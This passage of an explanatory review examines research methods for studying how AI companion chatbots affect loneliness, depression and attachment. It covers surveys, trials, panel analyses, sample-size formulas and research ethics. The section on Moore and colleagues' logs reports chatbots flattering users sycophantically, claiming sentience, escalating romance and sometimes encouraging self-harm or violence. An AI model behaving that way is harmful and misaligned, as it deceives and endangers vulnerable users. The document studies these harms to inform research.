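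Among people whose main reason for use was something other than companionship, heavier use was associated with higher well-being, with a slope of 0.30. Among companionship users, the slope was about zero (0.30 − 0.31). The gap in well-being between the groups therefore widens with heavier use because the others report feeling better, not because companionship users report feeling worse.

Self-disclosure, by contrast, had a slightly positive slope (0.08) for people with other reasons for using chatbots and a clearly negative one (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30) for companionship users. Among companionship users, those most willing to confide in a chatbot therefore had the lowest well-being. This may be because people in serious trouble have more to confide. Of the donated chats with the most personal disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

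Both patterns rest on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main reason. Neither was statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from people's descriptions, and the intensity pattern was not significant in the donated chats either.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to use chatbots for companionship and more willing to confide in them. They also had lower well-being, and using a chatbot for companionship did not seem to make up for this, since the link between a small social circle and low well-being was about as strong among companionship users as among other users.

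Donors chose which conversations to share and had to install a browser extension to do it. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate who is likely to donate and adjust for it, but no method can recover the conversations that people were too embarrassed to share. The data don't fully support the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, because the survey measured each person only once and its measure of well-being covered much more than loneliness.

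Using AI for companionship is associated with feeling worse in some groups but not in others. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human contacts. Among the users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. A retired person who lives alone and a 22-year-old who acts out a romance on Character.AI are both called "companion users", but they may have little else in common.

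### Logs from people who came to harm

The chats in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* come from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Moore and colleagues found them through an online survey, word of mouth, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking in their chats. About half of the logs involved supposed scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved a belief that the AI had become sentient. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

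The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages. After reading samples of them, a team that included a psychiatrist defined 28 codes, such as "the chatbot attributes grand significance to the user" and "the user expresses isolation". A Gemini 3 model then scored how well each code fitted every message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes a score of 7 counted as a match, but the team required 9 for those about harm.

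On a test set of 560 code assignments, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Its kappa was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the human raters. The team also checked by hand every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, so more than a third of the violence flags were false alarms, even in logs full of distress.

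More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbots told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Every user expressed a romantic or friendly bond with the chatbot. When a user declared romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next few messages and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient.

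Conversations also continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, but it is equally possible that people say "I love you" when they are already settling in for a long talk.

The chatbots' replies to people in danger were inconsistent. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They did worse with violent thoughts, discouraging them in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%. Both are alarming, but they come from only 82 messages by a few people.

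Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs that showed no delusions, so the sample includes only harmed users. None of these percentages therefore measures the rate of harm among users in general, and the study can't show whether such cases occur in one user in a thousand or one in ten million.

It also can't show which behaviours set these conversations apart. A chatbot presented itself as sentient in 18 of the 19 logs. If researchers collected logs from 19 equally heavy users who came to no harm, finding this behaviour in only two would be a strong lead, but finding it in 18 would mean it couldn't distinguish the two groups. Making this comparison with the same 28 codes would be a sensible next step, which epidemiologists call a case-control study.

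### Surveys and reverse causation

A survey of the general population lets researchers calculate how common a symptom is. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analysed answers from 20,847 people in spring 2025. About one in ten used AI at least daily. Of these, 32.0% had symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of the other respondents.

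The researchers report an odds ratio of 1.29 after adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For people who used AI less than daily, the odds of depression were 0.259 / 0.741, or about 0.35. Multiplying by 1.29 gives 0.45, which corresponds to a probability of 31%. Odds that are 29% higher therefore mean about 5 more people with depression in every hundred.

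The details don't point clearly to AI as the cause. If AI use led to depression, the heaviest users should have the most symptoms. But compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale, while those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. These estimates are too imprecise to establish a real difference between the two groups, but they don't show symptoms rising steadily with use. Adjusting for social media use didn't change the results. Using AI for personal reasons was linked to depressive symptoms, while using it for work or school was not.

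*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between overall AI use and depressive symptoms. But students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to look things up had slightly fewer.

Like the JED Foundation's survey of students, these surveys can't show whether the depression or the AI use came first. AI use may lead to depression, but the reverse is also possible, since someone who is depressed may avoid friends and end up talking to a chatbot. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit both explanations equally well. The results also fit a third explanation, in which something else, such as losing a job, causes both.

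The same problem can make a helpful product look harmful. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* describes a hypothetical man called Jonny whose score on a loneliness scale falls from 32, the maximum, to 22 while he talks to a chatbot every day. He is much less lonely than he was but still lonelier than most people, so a researcher who assessed him only at the end would count him as a lonely heavy user.

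Perlis's team used a target trial emulation to try to get closer to cause and effect. Researchers using this method write down the trial they would like to run, including who could join and what would count as treatment. They then imitate it with existing data by comparing people who happened to receive the treatment with similar people who didn't. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), the treatment was using AI several times a week or more. Frequent users' depression scores at follow-up were 0.18 points lower than others', with a plausible range from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

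That range excludes a one-point rise, roughly the gap between daily users and non-users in the first survey. HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression* reports that the team concluded the earlier link may have arisen from confounding, meaning differences between the groups other than AI use. This is reassuring for the average user, but only 16.3% of the 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up. If people who became severely depressed stopped answering surveys, the analysis would have missed the cases that matter most. It also grouped all AI use together, so someone who drafts emails with ChatGPT counted the same as someone who talks to it about being lonely.

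### Following the same people for a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year about their social use of chatbots. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that in each survey 26 to 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

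With repeated surveys, researchers can test which change comes first. The usual method is a cross-lagged analysis. Write *L* for loneliness, *C* for chatbot use, and the numbers 1 and 2 for two successive surveys:

*L*₂ = *a* × *L*₁ + *b* × *C*₁ + error

*C*₂ = *c* × *C*₁ + *d* × *L*₁ + error

The terms *a* and *c* account for lonely people tending to stay lonely and chatbot users tending to stay chatbot users. The terms *b* and *d* are the "cross-lagged" effects. If *b* is positive, people who use chatbots more become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If *d* is positive, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more. Both can be true, in which case a person's loneliness and chatbot use could keep increasing each other.

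Folk and Dunn found signs of such a loop on one measure. People who felt more emotionally isolated reported more social chatbot use four months later, and those whose chatbot use increased tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

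The more worrying half of the result therefore depends on a single question about isolation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says this makes sense because a feeling of isolation changes more easily than a person's stable sense of how connected they are. That may be so, but one question is also a noisier measure than a full questionnaire. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

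A cross-lagged analysis is good at ruling out the simplest form of reverse causation. If loneliness drives chatbot use but chatbot use doesn't affect loneliness, *b* should be about zero in a well-measured study. The analysis is worse at accounting for stable differences between people. A shy man may be lonelier and fonder of chatbots than other people in every survey. Because each survey measures his loneliness imperfectly, his chatbot use can seem to predict his later loneliness.

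A newer version, the random-intercept model, compares people with themselves instead. Suppose the woman in the running example usually scores 50 for loneliness and talks to her chatbot for five hours a week. The model tests whether her loneliness is above 50 at the next survey after a period when she talks to it for eight hours a week. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this model to 1,923 older Dutch adults surveyed over about ten years. Using the internet more for social purposes predicted slightly less loneliness later, while loneliness did not predict a change in internet use. So the model doesn't always find that technology makes people lonely, or that technology use and loneliness affect each other.

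Neither version can account for an outside event that affects one thing first and the other later. If the woman starts working nights in March, she may talk to the chatbot more by April because nobody else is awake, and lose touch with her friends by August. The night shift caused both changes, even though the chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moving house and break-ups, which helps, but no questionnaire can cover everything that happens to people in a year.

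Surveys four months apart could miss an effect that builds and fades within two weeks. Chatbots may also affect loneliness in several ways at once. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely at the next survey. But they were also more anxious about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness later.

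This panel is weaker evidence about causes than the trials but better evidence about ordinary use, because people chose their own chatbots and used them as they liked for a year. Its result points in the same direction as that of the deactivation experiment, in which people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Together, the two studies make a small harmful effect on loneliness more believable than either would alone.

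### Court cases and rare harms

Trials and panels reveal little about very rare events. If a month of use contributed to a psychiatric emergency in one person in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would have about a 2% chance of including such a case. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so the same risk would mean about 4,000 emergencies.

Such cases tend to become known through families, doctors and courts. Moore and colleagues cite seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. They also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide.

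A lawsuit presents one side's argument, and cases reach court only when there is a grieving family, a lawyer and a surviving chat log. Still, a complete log can establish that a product sold to the public encouraged a suicidal teenager, and in what circumstances. One authentic case is enough to refute a company's assurance that this can't happen.

Establishing what would have happened without the chatbot is much harder. Many people who die by suicide have never confided in a chatbot, and those who do may turn to one because they are already in despair. Doctors face the same difficulty when a patient falls ill after taking a new drug. They report the case anyway, because a cluster of similar reports can justify a proper study or a warning long before anyone knows how common the problem is. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised records of such events involving chatbots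 with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that ended without reported harm.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies sometimes change a companion overnight for all its users. In 2023 Replika's developer removed erotic role-play from the app, and OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o, the model used in most of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied. Such changes are natural experiments, in which an outside event rather than a researcher determines who is affected. They avoid the usual form of reverse causation, because a user's loneliness didn't cause the company to update its software when it did.

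The simplest analysis compares people before and after, but other things may change in the same weeks. A better one subtracts the change among similar people whose companion stayed the same:

effect = (after − before, affected users) − (after − before, unaffected users)

If distress rises from 40 to 52 among users of the updated app and from 38 to 41 among users of another app, the estimated effect is 12 − 3, or 9 points. This assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. It also requires measurements from before the update, which researchers rarely have because companies seldom announce updates long in advance.

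Old social media posts can partly fill that gap. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses them for quasi-experiments, which compare groups that were not randomly assigned. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the effects of AI companions depend heavily on context. Posts are an uneven record, though, because someone heartbroken over losing a chatbot may post every day, while someone who isn't upset has little reason to write about it.

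Psychiatric Times reports that Character.AI decided to limit users under 18 to two hours a day and to end their open-ended chats. Researchers could use this change for a cleaner study, comparing 17-year-olds, who lose open-ended chats, with 18-year-olds, who keep them. The two groups are otherwise very similar, although some 17-year-olds will lie about their age or move to another app.

The evidence about losing an AI companion is mostly descriptive. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reviews accounts in which the deletion or loss of a companion was meaningful to people, and points out that such studies can't estimate how common this is. In OpenAI's survey, heavy users of the voice mode reported slightly more distress than other users when the chatbot's voice or personality changed. Fear of losing the chatbot also recurs in the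 logs in Moore's study. Users devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next, and one threatened to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend.

Users can be angry about a chatbot update for reasons other than grief. Scientific American notes that Replika charges for some relationship types, such as partner or spouse, so a user who complains about a lost feature may mainly want the product they paid for. Even real grief doesn't show that the relationship was bad for someone, since people also grieve for friends who did them good. It does show that a company can hurt its users by withdrawing a chatbot as well as by offering one. Researchers would have to ask those users again six months later to find out whether they ended up better off.

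## How far a study can reproduce a real relationship

None of the trials assigned anyone to the kind of AI relationship that causes the most concern, one that a person sought out, built around a character they liked and kept up for a year or more. With more money and better designs, researchers could reproduce some of these conditions, but not all of them, because they can't assign a participant to want a companion.

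### Who takes part

Kirk and colleagues recruited their participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave them £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week. Guingrich and Graziano paid $20 an hour to Prolific users with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work. Such people turn up every day and follow instructions, which a month-long trial depends on. But someone paid $20 an hour to talk to Replika may have little in common with someone who downloads it after a divorce.

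A sample that matches the census may include too few people who already use AI for companionship to study them separately. In the four-week British trial, only 4% of participants, about 80 people, had been using AI for companionship or support every day. Roughly 32 of them would have received one of the two warmer chatbots and 32 one of the two colder ones. With groups that small, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.7 or more, far larger than any the trials found. The averages mostly describe people who had rarely or never used AI for company.

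Researchers can instead recruit people who already have a companion. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026), for example, surveyed 277 active users. Such a sample captures the relationships researchers want to study but leaves out everyone who tried a companion and gave it up. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) mentions a survey of students who used Replika, 90% of whom felt moderate to high social support from it. Students who felt no support had less reason to keep using the app, so the 90% figure isn't a good estimate of how often Replika helps the people who try it.

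Researchers could study people who have chosen to have a companion by recruiting them as they sign up for a companion app. If the company gave a random half of its new users access at once and asked the rest to wait a month, researchers could compare the two groups fairly. Some of those waiting would install a competitor's app, which would shrink the difference between the groups, so researchers would need to ask about that.

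### Topics, characters and time

Kirk and colleagues let people choose what to discuss from menus of 25 topics. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, list frequent and diverse conversations over time as a feature that chatbot exchanges share with close human relationships. A menu and a ten-minute slot restrict that diversity. The woman in the running example writes when she can't sleep, about whatever happened that day. A study participant with the same troubles might discuss careers because she had chosen relationships the day before.

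Researchers can let participants talk to a chatbot about anything, for as long as they like. Some will barely use it, but the comparison between groups stays fair if it includes everyone assigned to each group. It then estimates the effect of having access to a chatbot, which may be more useful to a regulator than the effect of using one for a fixed ten minutes.

The chatbot itself is harder to reproduce. Guingrich and Graziano used Replika, a real product whose behavior they couldn't control. Kirk's team ran their own copy of a model, so they could set the dose precisely, but their participants didn't create their own characters. A research app could combine some of this realism and control by letting participants design a character and, if they already had a companion, bring their old conversations with them. The researchers would then vary one trait, such as how readily the character agrees.

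A study may not need to be long to capture how a relationship begins. Guingrich and Graziano cite earlier work suggesting that relationships with chatbots form after about a week of regular contact, and in the British trial, people's views of their chatbot as a tool or a friend showed no clear change after the first week. But a month is far too short to capture slower social effects, such as friends no longer inviting someone out.

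Researchers could also randomise the length of a trial. One group could lose access to its chatbot after four weeks and another after eight, with both answering the same questions in week four. If only the first group becomes sadder about its conversations ending, the sadness is a reaction to losing access soon. If both groups do, attachment is probably growing. This would settle the main doubt about the late rise in separation distress that Kirk's team found.

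Keeping participants in a trial makes its comparisons fairer but can make its conditions less realistic. Few people left the British trial, and drop-out didn't differ between the versions of the chatbot, which protects the comparison between them. But participants had a financial reason to continue, whereas outside a trial, people who find a chatbot dull stop using it. The results therefore include the effects of a month of conversation on people who would otherwise have left in the first week.

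Losing people can do more damage than keeping reluctant ones. If the people who leave one group differ from those who stay, and the other group has no such difference, the error in the comparison is:

error = share who left × difference between leavers and stayers

If 10% of a chatbot group leave a trial and are 0.5 standard deviations (SD) lonelier than those who stay, the trial will understate the group's loneliness by 0.05 SD. If 60% leave, about the share Fang and colleagues lost between enrolment and the final analysis, the same difference in loneliness would produce an error of 0.30 SD, which is larger than most of the effects these trials are designed to detect.

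### How many people a trial needs

By the usual standards of an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people a trial needs in each of two equal groups is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect. Because the formula squares *d*, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

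Some harms are events that either happen or don't, such as a psychiatric emergency. If the event happens to a proportion *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, the formula becomes:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000, this gives 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 people in each group.

| Difference to detect | People in each group |
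| --- | --- |
| *d* = 0.5 | 63 |
| *d* = 0.2 | 392 |
| *d* = 0.1 | 1,568 |
| *d* = 0.02 | 39,200 |
| A rise from 21% to 25.3% | about 1,500 |
| A rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| A rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000 | about 2.35 million |

In the British trial, the difference in "dependency profiles" between warm and cold chatbots was roughly a rise from 21% to 25.3%. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people across the two warm doses and 800 across the two cold ones, roughly half of what a trial designed to detect a difference of that size would need.

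These figures assume that nobody drops out. If 11% of people leave, researchers have to start with 440 in each group to finish with 392. Measuring everyone at the start can reduce the number needed. If first and last scores correlate at *r*, adjusting for the first score multiplies the number needed by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, a study would need about 200 people per group instead of 392.

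No such adjustment solves the problem of studying rare events. A trial needs about 70 cases in total to detect a doubling in an event's rate, so the rarer the event, the more people the trial needs. Even if none of *n* people has an event, a standard rule says the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For 2,000 people that is 1.5 per 1,000, which would mean 150,000 cases among 100 million users.

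A harm concentrated in a few people is nearly as hard to find. If a chatbot makes 5% of users lonelier by 0.5 SD and does not affect the rest, the average changes by 0.025 SD, and a trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to detect the change. If researchers could identify and recruit only the affected 5%, they would need 63 in each group. Identifying vulnerable users would help more than any affordable increase in sample size, but researchers often exclude those users to protect them.

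A trial with a few thousand people can detect a small average change in loneliness, mood, reliance or confidence if the change appears within weeks. It will probably miss a doubling of suicides or psychotic episodes, harm limited to a small, unidentified group, and the gradual loss of a friendship over two years. To study rare emergencies, researchers would do better to link companies' usage records to hospital records, with users' consent, and accept weaker evidence about causes.

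### Experiments in ordinary use

Companies have enough users to run much larger experiments. In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose whom to invite, remind or pay to use something, and each person then decides whether to use it.

Here is an invented example. A company invites a random half of 80,000 users to try a companion mode. Of those invited, 50% use it, compared with 30% of the others, so the invitation raised use by 20 percentage points. A month later, the invited group is 0.02 SD lonelier on average. If the invitation affected loneliness only by persuading people to use the mode, the 20% it persuaded must account for the whole difference:

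effect on those who responded = 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 SD

Besides random invitations, this calculation assumes that the invitation puts no one off using the mode, that users don't affect one another, and that the invitation affects loneliness only through use of the mode. The last assumption is the easiest to violate. A message such as "You've been quiet lately" might itself make someone feel lonely. If it directly raised average loneliness by 0.01 SD, dividing by 0.20 would turn that into an error of 0.05 SD, half of the estimated effect. The estimate would also be unreliable if the invitation led people who already used the mode to use it more.

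Even when the assumptions hold, the 0.10 SD estimate applies only to people who tried the mode because of the invitation. The 30% who would have used it anyway include most of the people with a serious attachment. To learn about them, the company could invite randomly chosen users to take a week off.

Researchers can also randomise one feature of a chatbot among its existing users, such as how affectionate it is, whether it remembers old conversations, or whether it suggests stopping after an hour. This is more realistic than giving people a research chatbot, because they keep their own companion, topics and habits. Like other comparisons between chatbots, it can't show whether users would be better off without a chatbot.

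Removing a feature also measures the effect of losing it along with the effect of living without it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. If a company makes half of its companions colder and those users become sadder, the sadness doesn't show that warmth had been good for them. The company could partly avoid this problem by randomising new users, or by giving a planned update to a random half of users a few months before the others.

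Repeated short surveys in daily life are good for finding out when an effect occurs. A phone app asks the user two or three questions several times a day, such as how lonely they feel and whom they have talked to since the last survey. People don't have to remember how they felt a week ago, and researchers can see whether a user's loneliness falls after a late conversation with an AI companion and returns by morning. Averaging many answers also reduces noise. If any two of a person's answers have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 20 answers has about half the variance of a single answer.

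On their own, these surveys can't separate cause from effect. Asking the questions may also change the answers, as it may have done for the control group in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment. The two methods work better together. A company could randomise a feature while a random sample of users answers short surveys for a month or two.

### Whether scales made for people and drugs fit AI

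All of these designs need a measure of attachment or dependence, but researchers disagree about what to measure. In psychology, an attachment bond means that a person wants to stay close to the other party, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feels distressed when separated from it. Liking something and using it every day don't amount to attachment in this sense.

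Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied that definition to 12 studies of robots and chatbots in a 2026 review for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan reports that they concluded the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, although people can form bonds that mean a great deal to them. The team no longer had the records of the first literature search, so it had to check and rebuild its list of studies, and it does not claim to have found them all. The conclusion is mainly about what researchers have measured and does not rule out that some users are attached or addicted.

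De Freitas disagrees. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, summarised in an article from Harvard's business school, he argues that attachment theory is the right framework for these relationships and that they show all four markers of attachment. *Human-AI attachment*, a review of how such bonds form, describes a similar split between researchers who insist on the classic definition and those who use the word more loosely.

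The secure base is probably the hardest marker to establish, because the evidence for it lies outside the chat. If the woman finds the courage to ring her sister because she knows she can talk it over with the chatbot afterwards, she is using it as a secure base. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week about distress at separation and the wish to talk between sessions, but not about whether the chatbot made them bolder elsewhere. A study without such a question can easily record the worrying signs of attachment and miss the most useful one.

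The test for addiction is whether people lose control of a habit, let it crowd out the rest of their lives, or continue even though it is hurting them. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. Many questionnaires borrow from older ones. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers have adapted scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, or written their own lists of symptoms such as craving and withdrawal, and these measures may confuse emotional with practical dependence. A programmer and a lonely widower might both agree that they would struggle without ChatGPT and get the same score, though one needs it for work and the other for company.

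Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found eight studies of psychological or emotional dependence on AI. Only three measured problematic use in terms of an emotional relationship, and the other five used addiction frameworks. The evidence built on these measures is also fairly weak. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan classed 16 of 22 empirical studies as lower-leverage evidence and the other six as moderate.

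Some people describe something that sounds like addiction. In a study covered in PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, researchers analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 online boards. They found users who had tried and failed to quit, and whose thoughts were dominated by the chatbot. People who write about failing to quit are an unusual group, so the posts show that this happens but not how often. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' grief and anger after Replika removed erotic role-play to withdrawal, but notes that these reactions may not be clinically diagnosable.

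Some newer questionnaires were written for AI rather than adapted from ones about drugs or smartphones. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026), in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, developed a 15-item scale in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. It has separate scores for emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating AI with respect or moral concern. People who took it twice gave consistent answers. Higher scores went with loneliness and social anxiety, but also with positive well-being, so researchers shouldn't treat a high score as a harm.

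*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, suggests measuring inflexibility, meaning how badly people cope when a particular AI relationship changes, instead of how strong the attachment is. Researchers could test this idea by measuring inflexibility and general dependence on AI before an update, then checking whether inflexibility improves predictions of who is still distressed months later. The measure is still a proposal and should not be used for diagnosis. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* gives a related warning about its own outcome measure, which combines signs of compulsive use with signs of a one-sided bond. It calls this dependence "problematic" rather than "pathological" and rules out using the scores to estimate how common a disorder is.

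### Answers, behaviour and guesses about the purpose

Behaviour can expose errors in what people report, but only if both measures cover the same thing. In Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI, chat logs showed companionship for 92.9% of people, while 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Someone who mostly writes stories and once asked for comfort could answer the survey truthfully and still be in the 92.9%. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) describes the 11.8% as the people who acknowledged companionship, and treats the gap as a sign that students underestimate their emotional engagement with AI. The figures don't support that conclusion, because the two measures cover different things.

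The goodbye test in the British trial is a better check because it gave people a choice with a small downside. How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship affected whether people said goodbye after a month, but not after a single session. Politeness alone wouldn't explain this difference, since polite people would presumably behave much the same in both studies.

Time spent is the easiest behaviour to record, but also the easiest to misread. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use can be enjoying the chatbot casually, seeking occasional reassurance, or relying on it as a central part of how they manage their emotions. Behaviours such as reopening the chatbot after deciding to stop, or cancelling plans to talk to it, are more informative. A phone can record the reopening, but researchers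 would still have to ask about cancelled plans.

Participants may also work out what a study is about. In three of their four surveys, Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether the chatbot or the word games had harmed or helped their relationships with family and friends. This question shows participants what the researchers are looking for, and someone who thinks chatbots are bad for people may start to notice quarrels they would otherwise have forgotten.

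Comparing two versions of a chatbot reduces the bias from participants guessing the study's purpose, because people in both groups can make the same guess and don't know which version they have. The bias remains serious when one group uses AI and the other gives it up. Researchers can place the important questions among many others, ask at the end what people thought the study was for, and check whether the result holds among those who guessed wrong. They can also tell a random half of the sample to expect good effects and the other half to expect bad ones. If the answers follow what people were told, the questionnaire isn't reliable enough to measure a small effect.

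### Results that arrive after the product has changed

Kirk and colleagues ran their trials between April and June 2025 on a model several orders of magnitude smaller than the largest of the time. Research on companions has trouble keeping up with the technology even without a trial. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, describes companions as a technology moving faster than the research on it. *AI Companions* presents a Stanford University report that grew out of a workshop in November 2025 and came out ten months later.

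The next products may differ from today's chatbots. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. OpenAI opened them on December 2, 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

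Nearly all the trials studied a chatbot that responds only when its user writes. An agent that can act unprompted might notice that a user hasn't seen her sister for a month and offer to book a train, or it might decline the sister's invitation because the user looks busy. Minutes of conversation would be a poor measure of exposure to such an agent, since its largest effect on her social life might involve no conversation. Researchers would also find it harder to separate emotional from practical dependence using questionnaires if the same agent comforts her and pays her bills.

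Findings about how people think should carry over best. People who mistake selected evidence for independent evidence will become overconfident whichever model selects it. First impressions will probably remain a poor guide to what people want after a month, although the products that lose their appeal may change. The two-week trial of giving up AI suggested that AI displaces small human contacts. This effect might grow stronger with agents, because they can take over more of the favours people ask of one another.

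Exact numbers are less trustworthy. The dose at which attachment peaked depends on what people in 2025 found strange in a machine, and they may get used to it. The weak effects of memory came from short summaries of a few weeks' conversations, so they are a poor guide to the effect of an agent that can read ten years of email. In general, finding no effect from ten minutes of use a day is weak evidence that a product that runs all day would have none.

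Some limits on chatbot relationships are design choices. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith and colleagues argue that chatbots make only superficial requests of their users, and that users therefore miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them. A company could build a companion that asks more of its users, but researchers would need a new trial to learn whether it helps those users or exploits them.

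Researchers can keep their results useful for longer by tying them to a model's behaviour instead of its name. Kirk's team placed the typical 2025 model on their dose scale, and an evaluator could place a 2027 model on it in an afternoon. The scale can predict the new model's effects only if that model differs mainly in how strongly it seeks a relationship, so researchers would have to check the predictions with people from time to time. They could do that with a standing panel, randomly assigning new volunteers each quarter to a current product or to an old model that stays the same. An open model can serve as the old one, even when it is out of date, because a company can't withdraw copies that researchers have already downloaded. If the old model's effects also change from year to year, the people or their circumstances have changed as well as the technology.

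## Protecting participants and overseeing the research

Researchers who keep assigning new volunteers to chatbots to test for harm will sometimes harm a volunteer. They may have to create a relationship between a person and an AI to learn whether such relationships are bad for people. The most informative trial would have lonely people spend a year with an AI companion designed to be hard to leave, but no ethics board (a committee that reviews research on people before it starts) should approve it.

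Boards weigh the likely benefits of a study against the risks to the people in it. In the guidelines *Human Participants in AI Research*, Google DeepMind researcher McKee (2023) recommends that AI studies aim for "minimal risk", which US federal rules define as no more harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. This definition works badly for AI companions because millions of people now talk to affectionate chatbots in daily life. A trial of one could therefore count as minimal risk however harmful such chatbots turn out to be.

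A board could ask instead how much risk the trial adds compared with what each participant would have done anyway. A third of the people in the four-week British trial had used AI for company or support in the past year. Ten more minutes a day with a chatbot was probably a small change for them, but talking to one about their feelings every weekday would have been new for the other two-thirds.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

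Informed consent means that people agree to take part after learning what the study involves, its risks and benefits, what they will be paid and how they can leave. Attachment makes this harder. On the first day, the woman in the running example could read and understand the warning "you may become attached to the chatbot", but she couldn't know how missing it in week eight would feel. By then, her wish to stay in the trial might be a sign of dependence. Researchers should therefore ask participants again during a long trial whether they want to continue, and a person rather than the chatbot should ask them.

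Participants in the British trial had a weekly task in which they discussed whether they were willing to continue with the study. It was one of several tests of influence whose results Kirk and colleagues plan to publish separately. Knowing whether a chatbot can persuade people to stay would be useful, but a trial that measures this also needs to give participants a way to withdraw that doesn't involve the chatbot.

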